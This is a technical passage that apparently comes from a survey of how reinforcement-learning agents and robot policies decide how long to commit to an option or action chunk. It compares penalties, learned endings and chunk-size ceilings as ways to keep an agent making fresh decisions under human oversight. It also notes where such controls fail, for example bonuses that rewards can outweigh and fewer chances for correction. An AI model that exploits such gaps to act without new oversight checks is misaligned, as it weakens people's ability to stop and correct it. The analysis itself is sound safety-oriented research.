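In this termination gradient, the sum covers every state-option pair, and μ measures how often the agent arrives in that state with that option running, with less weight on later visits. Because of the minus sign, training makes an option less likely to end in states where its advantage is positive and more likely where it is negative.

A second theorem covers the policies inside the options. Each primitive action gets credit for its effect on the whole discounted return, including rewards that arrive after the option has ended. For example, the first wheel command of "go to the shelf" gets credit for the cup reaching the table two options later. But methods that train each option only to reach its own subgoal stop assigning credit when the option ends, so a designer who wanted short horizons inside options would have more reason to consider those methods.

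Bacon and colleagues first tested option-critic in Four Rooms, with γ at 0.99 and a goal in one doorway. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal to a random place in another room. The option-critic agent recovered faster than two agents that used only primitive actions. Its options tended to end near doorways, although the researchers had not marked doorways as useful. On Atari, an agent with eight options beat an earlier agent with primitive actions in three of four games. In the submarine game Seaquest, a two-option agent used one option for moving up and the other for moving down.

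### Why options shrink to a single time step

In the Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues noticed that training tended to shorten the options. They expected this, because primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. The termination gradient also directly explains the shortening.

Suppose four options have values of 0.50, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.41 in some state. If the high-level policy always picks the best option, V is 0.50, and the four advantages are 0, −0.02, −0.05 and −0.09. None can be positive, because an agent loses nothing by ending an option it can immediately choose again. Training therefore raises β for the three worse options and leaves it unchanged for the best one.

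If the high-level policy sometimes explores, the best option can have a small positive advantage. With a random choice one time in ten, V falls to 0.496, and the best option's advantage is 0.004. That gives training a reason to keep the option running, but a very weak one, and errors in the value estimates can easily be larger. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, point out that another option may often look better during training merely because of such noise. (Harutyunyan also led the work on per-decision discounting.)

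Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinkage by adding 0.01 to every advantage. In the example with no exploration, the best option's advantage becomes 0.01, so training now lengthens that option. The second-best option's advantage is still negative, at −0.01.

Only under per-decision discounting would this shrinkage also shorten the agent's horizon.

### One option for the whole episode

Learned options can also fail in the opposite way. Klissarov and colleagues report that an option-critic agent sometimes ends up using a single option throughout all its episodes. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, show an example in which one option never ends and covers the robot's entire path. They blame badly chosen training settings for both failures.

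Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, trained option-critic with two options on simulated robot tasks and counted the time steps for which each option was active, averaged over 20 training runs. Only one option remained in substantial use. They argue that training quickly suppresses whichever option looks worse, so only the other gets more practice, which widens the gap.

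These counts do not measure how long each use of the dominant option lasted. An agent that ends an option after every time step and immediately picks it again would produce the same counts as an agent that never ends it, even though the first makes a decision at every time step and the second makes one per episode. The termination function distinguishes the two cases. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that termination functions in Four Rooms tended to settle at a constant 0 or a constant 1. This happened even in a version of option-critic with a penalty for switching, which Harb, Bacon and colleagues had designed to stop options from becoming shorter.

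A limit on the number of decisions would not restrain an agent whose β had settled at 0, because its single option could run for thousands of time steps without the high-level policy choosing again.

### A charge for switching

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, start from the idea that choosing an option takes computation, while following one is cheap. They call the price of choosing the deliberation cost. Their starting point is a constrained problem:

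maximise E[Q] subject to E[D] ≤ k

Here Q is the discounted return, D is the discounted number of switches, and k is the most switching the designers will accept. Solving this constrained problem directly takes a lot of computation and doesn't suit agents that learn without a model of their environment. Harb and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty η for each switch and maximise E[Q − ηD].

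The penalty replaces the advantage A in the termination gradient with A + η. An option then tends to end only where another choice is better by more than η. With η at 0.03, an option whose advantage is −0.02 has a corrected advantage of 0.01, so training lengthens it. The 0.01 that Bacon and colleagues added was a penalty of this type.

Longer options spread the charge over more time steps. If an option ends after every time step, the charge is η per time step. If γ is 0.99 and the option continues with probability 0.9 each time, it lasts 10 time steps on average, or about 9.2 with later time steps discounted, and the charge falls to about 0.11η per time step.

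Future switching costs can have their own discount factor, λ. When λ is 0, training counts only the cost of the present switch. When λ equals γ, the discount factor for rewards from the environment, training also counts the costs of later switches that the present one leads to. Harb and colleagues call the period that λ covers the "computational horizon". Because λ applies only to the agent's switching costs, lowering it to 0 doesn't reduce the weight given to distant rewards.

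Harb and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games, training for up to 80 million frames with charges between 0 and 0.03. With no charge, the probability of termination quickly rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted one time step. Higher charges quickly lowered the average termination probability. In Amidar, where the player moves around a grid of paths, the agent with a charge kept the same option along a path and ended it at certain intersections. Harb and colleagues report termination probabilities but do not give option durations, except for the one-step options that resulted from having no charge.

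The table gives final scores for some of their settings.

| Charge η | Discount λ on future charges | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.01 | γ | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| 0.02 | γ | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
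| 0.03 | γ | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

A charge of 0.02 with λ = 0 improved the score in all four games, but results varied a lot between settings. In Hero, a charge of 0.005 with λ = γ gave a score of 0.

The charge's effect on duration also varied between games. Harb and colleagues explain that the charge's strength depends on its size relative to the state values, so a game with many large rewards needs a larger charge. A designer therefore can't predict how long options will last from η alone. Klissarov and colleagues still describe the choice of η for a given environment as an open question, and Harutyunyan and colleagues call the method highly sensitive to it.

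### Turning the charge into a limit on duration

The constraint E[D] ≤ k limits how often the agent switches options, so it sets a minimum for an option's typical duration. A safety limit would need to set a maximum, so that the agent has to make a new decision before too long. Harb and colleagues did not study this problem, and the rest of this argument is inference from their formulas.

Reversing the sign of η would give the agent a small bonus for each switch. With a bonus of 0.03, the termination gradient uses A − 0.03. If the high-level policy always picks the best option, A is never positive, so A − 0.03 is always negative. Training then pushes β towards 1 for all options, including the best one. The bonus would work in this case, although it would mostly speed up a collapse that already happens without it.

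The bonus may fail if the high-level policy makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is carrying a tray at the top of a staircase and has four options, three of which would reduce its reward by 1. The high-level policy chooses at random one time in ten, so it picks a bad option with probability 0.075. Staying with the good option then has an advantage of 0.075, which is larger than the bonus, so training lowers β. The robot would learn to keep its current option in the states where a bad choice loses the most reward.

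This is a general weakness of penalties and bonuses, because a large enough reward for breaking a limit can outweigh them. If the designers multiplied all rewards by 100 and left η alone, the same bonus would have a hundredth of its former influence. By contrast, no reward can outweigh a constraint that rules out any option longer than 50 time steps, provided that something enforces it.

A bonus could also distort the task. If λ equals γ, the bonuses become part of what the whole agent maximises. With γ at 0.99, an agent that switched options at every time step for ever would collect bonuses worth 0.03 × 99 = 2.97, while delivering the cup earns at most 1. If delivery ended the episode, the robot would earn more by carrying the cup around and switching options than by delivering it. Setting λ to 0 avoids this, because the bonus then affects only the termination functions.

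Reversing the constraint, so that E[D] must be at least k, would still not limit how long each option runs. With γ at 0.99, an agent that switches every 10 time steps forever has a discounted number of switches of about 9.46. Another agent could switch at each of the first 10 time steps, for a total of about 9.47, and then run a single option forever. Both agents satisfy a requirement of 9.46. A ceiling on duration has to apply to every option each time it runs, as a hard time limit does.

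### Endings trained for predictability

In the termination critic, Harutyunyan and colleagues use reward to train only the policies inside the options. Each termination function learns to make the option's final state predictable by minimising that state's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An option that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0, while one that ends in any of four places with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits.

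The agent learns a model of each option that predicts where the option ends from any starting state. Another theorem relates changes in β to changes in these predictions. To make an option end more reliably in the doorway, training raises β there and lowers it in other states from which the option is likely to reach the doorway. The entropy would be 0 if the option always ended in the same state, whichever state that was, but in a small example, training usually led to the option ending in the state that the agent visited most.

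In Four Rooms, Harutyunyan and colleagues moved the goal among eight locations every 20 episodes. They compared the termination critic with option-critic plus a deliberation cost, over a range of settings for each. The termination critic learned faster on average, and its options ended in small regions. Its options were also more useful for planning, while those from option-critic had little advantage over primitive actions.

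This method discourages the collapse to one time step. An option that ended wherever it started would have unpredictable endings, because it starts in many different places. But the objective doesn't depend on how many time steps an option takes, so an option that reaches the doorway in 5 scores no better than one that takes 500. The method also assumes that every option eventually ends, and Harutyunyan and colleagues say that guaranteeing this while the options are still changing is an open problem. A person supervising such an agent might therefore know where its current option will end but not how long it will take.

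Later methods use other objectives that don't depend on duration. *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* trains options to end in states where their policies would act most differently. Kamat and Precup found that both options then stayed in use in the simulated robot tasks. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) adapts the termination critic to reward diversity instead of predictability.

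### Testing whether learned endings help

In the original Four Rooms task, option-critic agents reach the goal faster when they have more options. Researchers have often taken this as evidence that temporal abstraction helps. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) tested that interpretation by forcing some agents to end their option at every time step. These agents still had several options to choose from, but no option lasted longer than a primitive action.

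Their theory starts from the fact that an option's advantage cannot exceed zero when the high-level policy picks the best option. Training pushes β towards the rule they study, which keeps an option running only if continuing is worth more than choosing again. If the high-level policy uses the same values as this rule, the rule ends the option at every time step and so adds nothing.

The rule can do harm if the high-level policy explores and the rule doesn't. An exploring policy sometimes tries an option that looks slightly worse, in case it turns out to be better. It can switch only when the current option ends, but the rule keeps an option running as long as it looks best. Liu and Jing construct a case with two options and two actions in which the rule loses at least (T − 2)/64 in reward over T rounds, compared with the best possible choices. Always ending the option loses at most 64 ln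 T plus about 2. This is a worst case, and the rule's minimum loss exceeds the maximum loss from always ending the option only after about 44,000 rounds. Liu and Jing also give an example in which blocking exploration helps, because the untried option really is worse.

The experimenters compared learned endings with forced ones in Four Rooms, using one, two, four or eight options. The agents stored their values in tables and trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 time steps. In some versions of the task, a move could slip to a neighbouring cell or teleport the agent to a random one. The experimenters used 350 random seeds for each condition. They also trained neural networks in two continuous versions of the task, with 50 seeds each.

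The table shows how much learned endings changed the number of time steps needed to reach the goal over the last 100 training episodes. A negative number means learned endings did better.

| Version of the task | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, no disturbance | −23.8% | +0.7% | +11.1% |
| Tables, slips with probability 1/3 | −11.6% | −0.9% | +29.9% |
| Tables, slips with probability 1/2 | −18.8% | +4.8% | +37.0% |
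| Tables, teleports with probability 1/3 | −20.0% | +1.8% | +29.9% |
| Tables, teleports with probability 1/2 | −14.6% | +5.0% | +20.6% |
| Neural networks, agent controls its position | +5.3% | +0.3% | −29.0% |
| Neural networks, agent controls its acceleration | −1.0% | +0.2% | +16.4% |

In the tabular experiments, learned endings were better by 11.6 to 23.8 per cent with two options and worse by 11.1 to 37.0 per cent with eight. The 95 per cent intervals exclude zero in all ten comparisons. This fits the theory, because a high-level policy with more options has more to explore and so loses more when an option does not end. The neural results have no consistent direction, and with eight options their intervals are wide enough to include large effects in either direction.

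Adding options helped about as much when no option lasted beyond one time step. In another version of the task, each move carried a penalty of 1, and the experimenters calculated the expected number of time steps exactly after training. Agents that learned when to end their options needed about 963, 821, 377 and 117 time steps with one, two, four and eight options. Agents whose options were forced to end after one time step needed about 963, 822, 384 and 122.

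Liu and Jing attribute the benefit of extra options to a fault in how each option learns. The original settings turn small differences in estimated value into near-certain choices, so an option's policy often settles on the first action that looked good in a state and never tries the others. A typical option settled on a wrong action in about three fifths of states. Adding options didn't correct these errors, but it reduced the chance that every option was wrong in the same state. In one version of the task, that probability fell from 59 per cent with one option to 4 per cent with eight.

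They then fixed the problem by making the agent take a random action one time in ten during the second half of training. With a single option, this change reduced the average number of time steps the agent needed in the original task from 307 to 55, and performance improved in all 350 seeds. With eight options, the change made performance slightly worse.

The experiment suggests that a designer may be able to force short options without losing much performance, at least in a task like this. But short options also seem to do little to limit planning. The agents with forced endings had the shortest possible options and still learned routes to a distant goal, because γ stayed at 0.99 per time step. Both points are inferences from a small grid world. Liu and Jing regard the deliberation cost and the termination critic as stopgaps that don't remove the cause of the drift, but their proofs cover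 only endings trained on return, so it remains open whether a different objective could make learned endings reliably useful.

### Switching experts inside a language model

A deliberation cost can also control how long options last in a much larger system. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applied option-critic to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 32 small networks, called experts, and a router activates only four of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The active experts change at almost every token, so a computer without enough fast memory for all the experts has to keep loading them.

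Shen and Henderson added a controller to each layer. The controller picks 16 of the 32 experts, and the router can use only those until the controller switches to another set. The set of 16 is the option, and each generated token is a time step. They trained the controller and parts of the model with a reward for staying close to the original model's predictions, and included a penalty η in the termination gradient. They trained each setting once and tested it on 200 questions each from MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and MMMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU).

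The table gives their results, with mean durations calculated from the switching rates on MATH. The original model's switching rate is the share of tokens at which a set of 16 chosen by its own router would need replacing.

| Model | Switching rate on MATH | Mean duration, in tokens | MATH accuracy | MMLU accuracy | MMMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | about 1.7 | 71.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% |
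| η = 0.02 | 4.1% | about 24 | 64.0% | 72.5% | 59.5% |
| η = 0.03 | 1.3% | about 77 | 58.5% | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| η = 0.04 | 1.2% | about 83 | 55.0% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Fixed set of the 16 most-used experts | 0% | whole response | 53.5% | 55.5% | 42.0% |

Durations grew with η, but not in proportion. Raising η from 0.02 to 0.03 roughly tripled the mean duration, while raising it further to 0.04 added only a few tokens. The accuracy figures have margins of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points, so neighbouring settings are hard to tell apart. At the highest η, though, the model did hardly better on MATH than one that never switched. With only eight experts allowed at a time, the model switched on 5 to 9 per cent of tokens, down from 79 per cent, but its accuracy on MATH fell to 27.5 per cent or less.

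Shen and Henderson wanted to save memory by switching options less often, so they tested only penalties that lengthen options. Their options determine which experts, or parts of the network, may compute the next token, but the model still chooses a new token at every time step with access to all the earlier text. Keeping the same set of experts for 80 tokens therefore doesn't mean that the model has planned those 80 tokens, and forcing the set to change more often wouldn't stop the model from planning across the change.

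## Robot policies that execute actions in chunks

A robot that executes an action chunk commits to a whole series of movements in advance, whereas Shen and Henderson's language model still made a new choice for every token.

### Why robots predict many actions at once

Most of the robot policies in this section first learned by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns, without any reward, to output the commands they gave in each situation. Errors compound with this method because a slightly wrong command takes the robot to a position that no demonstration covers, where its next command is likely to be worse.

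In 2023, Tony Zhao, Vikash Kumar, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn introduced Action Chunking with Transformers, or ACT. It used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict a sequence of actions, or chunk, from each observation. According to *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ACT learned delicate movements better than policies that predicted single actions. It also averaged the predictions of overlapping chunks to make the motion smoother.

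A task of 200 time steps takes 200 decisions if the robot chooses one action at a time, but only four if it chooses chunks of 50. If each decision had a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, the robot would finish without a serious error 13 per cent of the time with single actions and 96 per cent of the time with chunks. This comparison overstates the benefit of chunks, since 50 commands are harder to predict than one, but it shows why fewer decisions can help. Chunks also keep the robot to one course of action. If half the demonstrators passed a vase on the left and half on the right, a policy that chose again at every time step might switch between the two and steer into the vase.

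ACT is now an old baseline. *Continue or Replan?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACT succeeds in 34.5 per cent of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, while a newer policy called LingBot-VLA succeeds in 89.9 per cent. LingBot-VLA is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, and like ACT, it outputs them in chunks.

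### Prediction and execution horizons

Roboticists call the number of actions in a chunk its prediction horizon. The execution horizon is the number of those actions the robot carries out, which can be anything up to the full chunk. LingBot-VLA has a prediction horizon of 50. The simulated robot carries out 50 actions a second, so each action lasts 20 milliseconds and a full chunk lasts one second. If the robot executes only the first 15 actions, it moves for 300 milliseconds and discards the remaining 700 milliseconds of predicted movement.

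The prediction horizon is the number of commands a policy outputs at once. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as how far ahead the policy plans, but that is the planning horizon, which can be much longer. For example, a policy could choose its next 50 commands for their effect 500 time steps later.

### How success varies with the execution horizon

Wang and colleagues tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model developed by Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. LIBERO's four groups of tasks cover different layouts, different objects, different goals, and longer tasks with several stages. They varied how many actions the robot executed from each chunk of 50, made 25 attempts at every task, and ran the experiment three times.

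| Actions executed from each chunk of 50 | Layouts | Objects | Goals | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.9% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 88.7% |
| 30 | 87.1% | 91.5% | 86.0% | 82.4% |
| 40 | 81.2% | 88.9% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| 50 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| Best fixed number found | 96.4% (5 actions) | 97.6% (13) | 93.9% (15) | 91.9% (15) |

Executing the whole chunk lowered the success rate by 19 to 30 percentage points compared with executing the best fixed number of actions. The success rate rises and then falls as the policy executes more actions from each chunk, though it rises only slightly between 10 actions and the best number.

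The rise was clearer on a real robot arm. Wang and colleagues made ten attempts at each of three tasks and scored the robot on how many of four stages it completed. In the task of putting a Rubik's cube on a plate, the robot scored 0 with an execution horizon of 5 actions and 81.5 per cent with 10. At very short horizons it hesitated or stalled, because the first few actions in each chunk were tiny movements. With 20 to 40 actions it often reached too far or hit the table, and above 40 it often dropped objects. Scores did not always rise to a single peak and then fall. In the cube task, the score fell to 54 per cent at 20 actions and returned to 81.5 per cent at 40, with wide variation between attempts.

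A simple model accounts for the rise and fall. Suppose a task takes L actions and the robot executes e of them from each chunk. It changes chunks L/e − 1 times, and each change costs δ, because a new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. Within a chunk, the robot drifts away from what a demonstrator would have done, and Wang and colleagues assume that this costs k·e·log e. The total loss is then

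(L/e − 1) δ + L k log e

The first term falls as e grows and the second rises. The loss is smallest at e = δ/k, or at the full chunk length if δ/k exceeds it. For example, when L = 200, δ = 0.02 and k = 0.002, the loss is 3.98 for single actions, 1.30 for 10 actions and 1.62 for 50. The formula for drift is an assumption, and Wang and colleagues use the model only to show that a best value of e can exist.

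A robot whose predictions hardly drift should execute the whole chunk. Results from a second version of π0.5, which predicted only 10 actions at a time, fit this. It usually did best when it executed all 10, and on the long tasks its success rate rose steadily from 76.0 per cent when it executed 2 actions to 90.4 per cent when it executed 10.

The best fixed share of each chunk to execute also depends on the task and the model. On RoboTwin, π0.5 picked up two bottles in 67 per cent of trials when it executed 40 per cent of each chunk, but in 30 per cent when it executed all of it. It pressed a stapler more often when it executed whole chunks (71 per cent of trials) than when it executed a fifth of each (44 per cent). GR00T N1.5, a robot model from Nvidia that predicts 16 actions, did best with 2 actions in one group of LIBERO tasks and with all 16 in another.

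### Reading the duration from the network

Wang and colleagues' method, AutoHorizon, chooses a new execution horizon for each chunk without further training. It uses the transformer's attention weights, which measure how strongly one part of the network's input or output influences the computation of another. In π0.5, all the actions in a chunk give nearly the same weight to the same parts of the camera image, so the later actions depend on an image that is out of date by the time the robot carries them out. The actions also attend strongly to the first and last actions in the chunk.

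For each predicted action, AutoHorizon calculates the average position in the chunk of the actions that this action attends to. This average moves forward from one predicted action to the next, and the position reached when it first almost stops advancing becomes the execution horizon. Actions whose attention is spread too widely do not count as stopping points. AutoHorizon also runs the same procedure backwards from the last action. If the two stretches together cover the chunk, the robot executes all of it.

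On LIBERO's long tasks, AutoHorizon's mean execution horizon was between 14 and 15 actions, close to the best fixed value of 15. The robot executed more actions per chunk while reaching for or carrying an object and fewer while grasping or placing it. AutoHorizon beat the best fixed horizon in all four groups, but by at most half a percentage point. In a separate test on LIBERO with the 10-action version of π0.5, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 96.9 per cent for AutoHorizon and 97.0 per cent for executing every chunk in full. Such a rule may help mainly by saving designers the search for a good fixed value.

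*ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two other signals from a policy's computation. Policies such as π0.5 produce a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. ChunkTrust compares a few possible durations, such as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. For each, it measures how much the share of rapid fluctuations in the planned movement changes during refinement. It then joins the planned movement to the robot's most recent actions and measures how uneven the speed would be. A duration scores well if this share changes little and the movement continues smoothly from the recent actions.

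The method also keeps a record of how well each duration scored earlier in the attempt, with older scores counting less. The robot then executes a number of actions equal to a weighted average of the candidate durations. If the weights were 0.5 for 10 actions, 0.3 for 20 and 0.2 for 30, the robot would execute 17 actions. The weights depend partly on random draws, so two identical situations may lead to different durations.

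In 1,600 simulated attempts with full chunks of 50 actions, the robot failed 50.2 per cent of the time when both signals were favourable and 97.4 per cent when both were unfavourable. These are correlations, and a difficult scene could cause both the unfavourable signals and the failure. But using the signals to set the duration raised the success rate of π0.5 from 56.7 to 63.5 per cent across all 50 RoboTwin tasks. On four of the tasks, with separately trained policies, it raised the success rate from 22 to 33 per cent and the number of chunks per attempt from 4.22 to 8.36. If attempts took about as many time steps as before, the mean duration was roughly 25 actions. The baseline on these four tasks executed all 50 actions, so some of the gain may come just from observing more often.

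### Learning the duration from success

Xu and colleagues argue that a robot needs to observe just before a delicate movement, and that a fixed schedule makes it observe at the wrong times. They kept the execution horizon at 50 but shortened the first chunk by varying amounts, which shifted all later observations. The average success rate across RoboTwin tasks was 93.65 per cent with the best first-chunk length for each task and 82.5 per cent with the worst.

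The best of 50 noisy measurements will exceed the worst even if timing makes no difference. In a task of placing two shoes, success ranged from 80 to 92 per cent, which chance alone could produce if each rate came from 100 trials. The best starting points were spread almost evenly over the 50 possibilities. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that critical moments vary between tasks, but luck would produce the same pattern.

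Better evidence comes from their method, the Bernoulli-Continuation Policy (BCP). It adds a small network to LingBot-VLA and leaves the original model unchanged. The possible durations are 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 50 actions. For each duration except the last, the small network gives a probability p of continuing to the next. The robot executes 15 actions with probability 1 − p₁, 20 actions with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and all 50 only if it continues seven times in a row. If every p were 0.9, it would execute the full chunk 48 per cent of the time, and the mean duration would be about 38 actions.

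These probabilities resemble 1 − β, where β is an option's termination function. But the robot draws all its continue decisions before it starts to move, so it can't base any of them on a new image taken after 15 actions.

Nobody knows the right duration for a given chunk, so Xu and colleagues train the small network by reinforcement learning on the outcome of the whole attempt. The reward is 0 for a failed attempt and about 1 for a successful one, with a bonus if the robot used fewer chunks than it would have by executing all 50 actions in each, and a smaller penalty if it used more. For example, if full execution takes 10 chunks, the reward is 1.15 for succeeding with 8 chunks and 0.95 for succeeding with 12.

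The bonus counteracts a drift toward shorter durations like the one in option-critic. When Xu and colleagues rewarded only success in a task of hanging a mug on a rack, the mean duration was about 31 actions, calculated from the number of actions and chunks per attempt. With the bonus, it was about 42, and success rose from 83 to 87 per cent. Even without the bonus, the duration could not fall to one time step, because the shortest duration on the list was 15.

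BCP raised average success across all 50 tasks from 89.9 to 93.9 per cent, with a mean duration of about 44 actions. A fixed horizon of 20 did no better than executing the full chunk, so shorter execution alone does not explain the gain. On a real robot, success at hanging a mug rose from 44 to 84 per cent. BCP changes only how much of each chunk the robot uses, so it cannot help much if the predicted movements are wrong from the start.

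*PolicyTrim*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), changes the robot's movements so that it can safely execute more of each chunk. It trains π0.5 in groups of eight attempts at the same task. Each attempt keeps the same execution horizon throughout, for example 5, 10 or 15 actions from a chunk of 15. A successful attempt earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to the share of each chunk that it used, while a failed attempt earns nothing, however long its execution horizon. Once some attempts succeed, training therefore favours movements that still work towards the end of a chunk.

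Without this training, raising the execution horizon from 5 to 15 reduced success on LIBERO's layout tasks from 97.8 to 94.1 per cent. With it, the robot reached 97.2 per cent at 15. A second stage of training rewarded finishing in fewer time steps, and success returned to 97.8 per cent. The tasks then took about 60 time steps instead of 108. Because the robot also observed a third as often, it needed about 4 chunks for a task that had previously taken about 22. (The largest saving was in LIBERO's object tasks, where the number of time steps fell to 51.4 per cent of the original. The paper's abstract gives this as a reduction of 51.4 per cent.)

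### The length of the chunk is a ceiling

The table shows one test of each of the four methods. The success rates come from different tasks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method and test | What sets the duration | Maximum | Duration observed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHorizon, LIBERO long tasks | Attention among predicted actions | 50 actions | Mean of 14 to 15 | 92.1%, against 91.9% with the best fixed horizon |
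| ChunkTrust, four RoboTwin tasks | Stability during refinement and continuity with recent movement | 50 actions | Mean of roughly 25, estimated | 33.0%, against 22.0% at 50 |
| BCP, all RoboTwin tasks | Learned probabilities of continuing | 50 actions | Mean of about 44 | 93.9%, against 89.9% at 50 |
| PolicyTrim, LIBERO layout tasks | Designers set it, after training that rewards long execution | 15 actions | 15 | 97.8%, the same as at 5 before training |

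In every row, the robot can execute at most the actions that its network has predicted. To continue, it has to take a new observation and predict another chunk. The size of the network's output therefore sets a hard limit on duration, whether a rule or training determines the duration. Option-critic has no such limit. A reward for longer execution could push BCP towards executing 50 actions every time, but never more than 50.

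Developers can increase a policy's maximum chunk length, but usually only by retraining it. OpenVLA-OFT predicts 8 actions and executes all 8, so PolicyTrim had no unused predictions with which to extend execution. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that making the model predict even slightly longer chunks badly damaged its accuracy, so they retrained it with chunks of 16 before applying the full method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise saw success drop sharply when they used more than 10 actions with the version of π0.5 trained to predict 10.

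The ceiling is a number of actions, so its length in seconds depends on how fast the robot executes them. Fifty actions last one second on LingBot-VLA's simulated robot, but would last five on the household robot, which runs at ten time steps a second. Limiting how long a robot acts without observing therefore requires setting both the number of actions and the rate at which the robot executes them.

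But the ceiling does not limit how distant a goal the robot's choices can serve. Before PolicyTrim, π0.5 executed 5 actions at a time and took about 250 time steps to complete LIBERO's long tasks, so each chunk contributed to a result up to about 50 chunks away. The policy had learned from people pursuing that result, so it could copy their purposeful behaviour without calculating future reward.

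Reinforcement learning can make this dependence on distant outcomes explicit. In BCP's mug task, an attempt lasted about 430 time steps, and the first choice of duration received credit for whether the mug ended up on the rack. The optimisation horizon therefore covered the whole attempt, although the execution horizon could not exceed 50 steps. Methods that learn values for whole chunks also count rewards that arrive after the chunk ends.

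### Reaction time, computation and smooth motion

A robot that executes long chunks is slower to respond to people. Xu and colleagues measured that LingBot-VLA takes 938 milliseconds to compute a chunk. Suppose a robot running this model stands still while it computes, and someone raises a hand to stop it just after it has taken an image. The robot finishes computing a chunk from that image and executes it before taking a new image, which shows the hand. It then needs another 938 milliseconds to compute a response. The table shows the resulting delays, calculated from these timings.

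| Actions executed per chunk | Movement before the next image | Longest wait for a response | Share of time spent moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 1.9 s | 2% |
| 15 | 300 ms | 2.2 s | 24% |
| 50 | 1,000 ms | 2.9 s | 52% |

A shorter execution horizon greatly reduces how far the robot moves before it can detect the hand, but most of the waiting time remains and the robot becomes very slow. These times also assume that the policy has learned to stop for a raised hand. A separate stop mechanism that overrides the motors does not have to wait for the next chunk.

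Li and colleagues studied how execution affects a robot's reactions to moving objects. They tested versions of π0.5 in two sets of simulated tasks and on a real arm, which had to place a moving cup, grasp a rolling can and pick a red cube from a conveyor belt. They did not test how the robot reacts when people enter the workspace or ask it to stop, so any conclusion about those cases has to be inferred from its reactions to objects.

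In both sets of simulated tasks, the best prediction horizon was about one second (25 actions at 25 per second and 30 actions at 30 per second). With longer chunks, the robot kept acting on a plan for an object that had since moved.

Observing more often did not always help. On the conveyor belt, an early saved version of the policy did best with an execution horizon of 5, at 71.1 per cent, while a later version did best with 15, at 66.7 per cent. The later version hardly moved in the first few time steps of each chunk. If it replanned too soon, it observed almost the same scene, predicted the same slow start and stayed nearly still. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw similar stalling on their own robot arm at short horizons. A designer who shortens the execution horizon for safety might therefore need to retrain the policy to start moving promptly.

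Frequent observation reduces performance partly because the robot has to wait for the network. In synchronous execution, the robot stops while it computes the next chunk, whereas in asynchronous execution it keeps carrying out the current one. With an execution horizon of 10, synchronous policies picked the right cube in 20 per cent of trials, while asynchronous ones succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent.

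Asynchronous execution makes short execution horizons practical, but it can increase how far a robot moves before reacting to someone in its way, because the robot keeps moving while it computes. If the network needs 200 milliseconds and starts again as soon as it finishes, the robot could move for up to 400 milliseconds before responding to a hand that appears just after an image. A synchronous robot with the same network that executed five 20-millisecond actions would move for only 100 milliseconds, although it would take longer to respond.

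Frequent replanning also makes motion less smooth, because each new chunk may not start where the last one ended. In the conveyor task, the best method kept successive chunks continuous. Another method that did this performed as well as one that computed its first actions faster. On the fast belt, raising the execution rate from 20 to 30 actions a second increased the best method's success rate from 13 to 93 per cent, because the robot finished each chunk sooner and observed again before the cube had moved far. Li and colleagues ran only 15 to 20 trials per setting on real robots, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

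They also tested a method that adapts the execution horizon to the policy's uncertainty. It predicts several chunks, measures how much they vary, and stops early when the variation is high. It never beat the best fixed horizon, and it failed on the stationary and fast belts. Predicting several chunks took extra time, and uncertainty was a poor guide to when the robot needed a new image, because the predicted chunks can agree closely even when the object is about to move away.

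The same weakness could matter for human control. AutoHorizon chooses long stretches while the robot is reaching or carrying, when its predictions seem reliable. The robot may also be moving fastest then, through space that a person might enter. ChunkTrust does not check new images within a stretch, and BCP fixes the length of each stretch before it begins. None of these methods accounts for whether someone is nearby, though a designer could add such a signal and shorten the stretch when a person approaches.

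Executing more actions between images does not always make a robot worse at handling changes in the scene. In two tasks, Wang, Chen and colleagues moved the target while a real robot was grasping. After they applied PolicyTrim, the robot's success rate stayed at 70 per cent in one task and rose from 65 to 70 per cent in the other. But an overseer who can correct the robot only when it takes a new image has fewer chances to do so if a task takes 4 chunks instead of 22.

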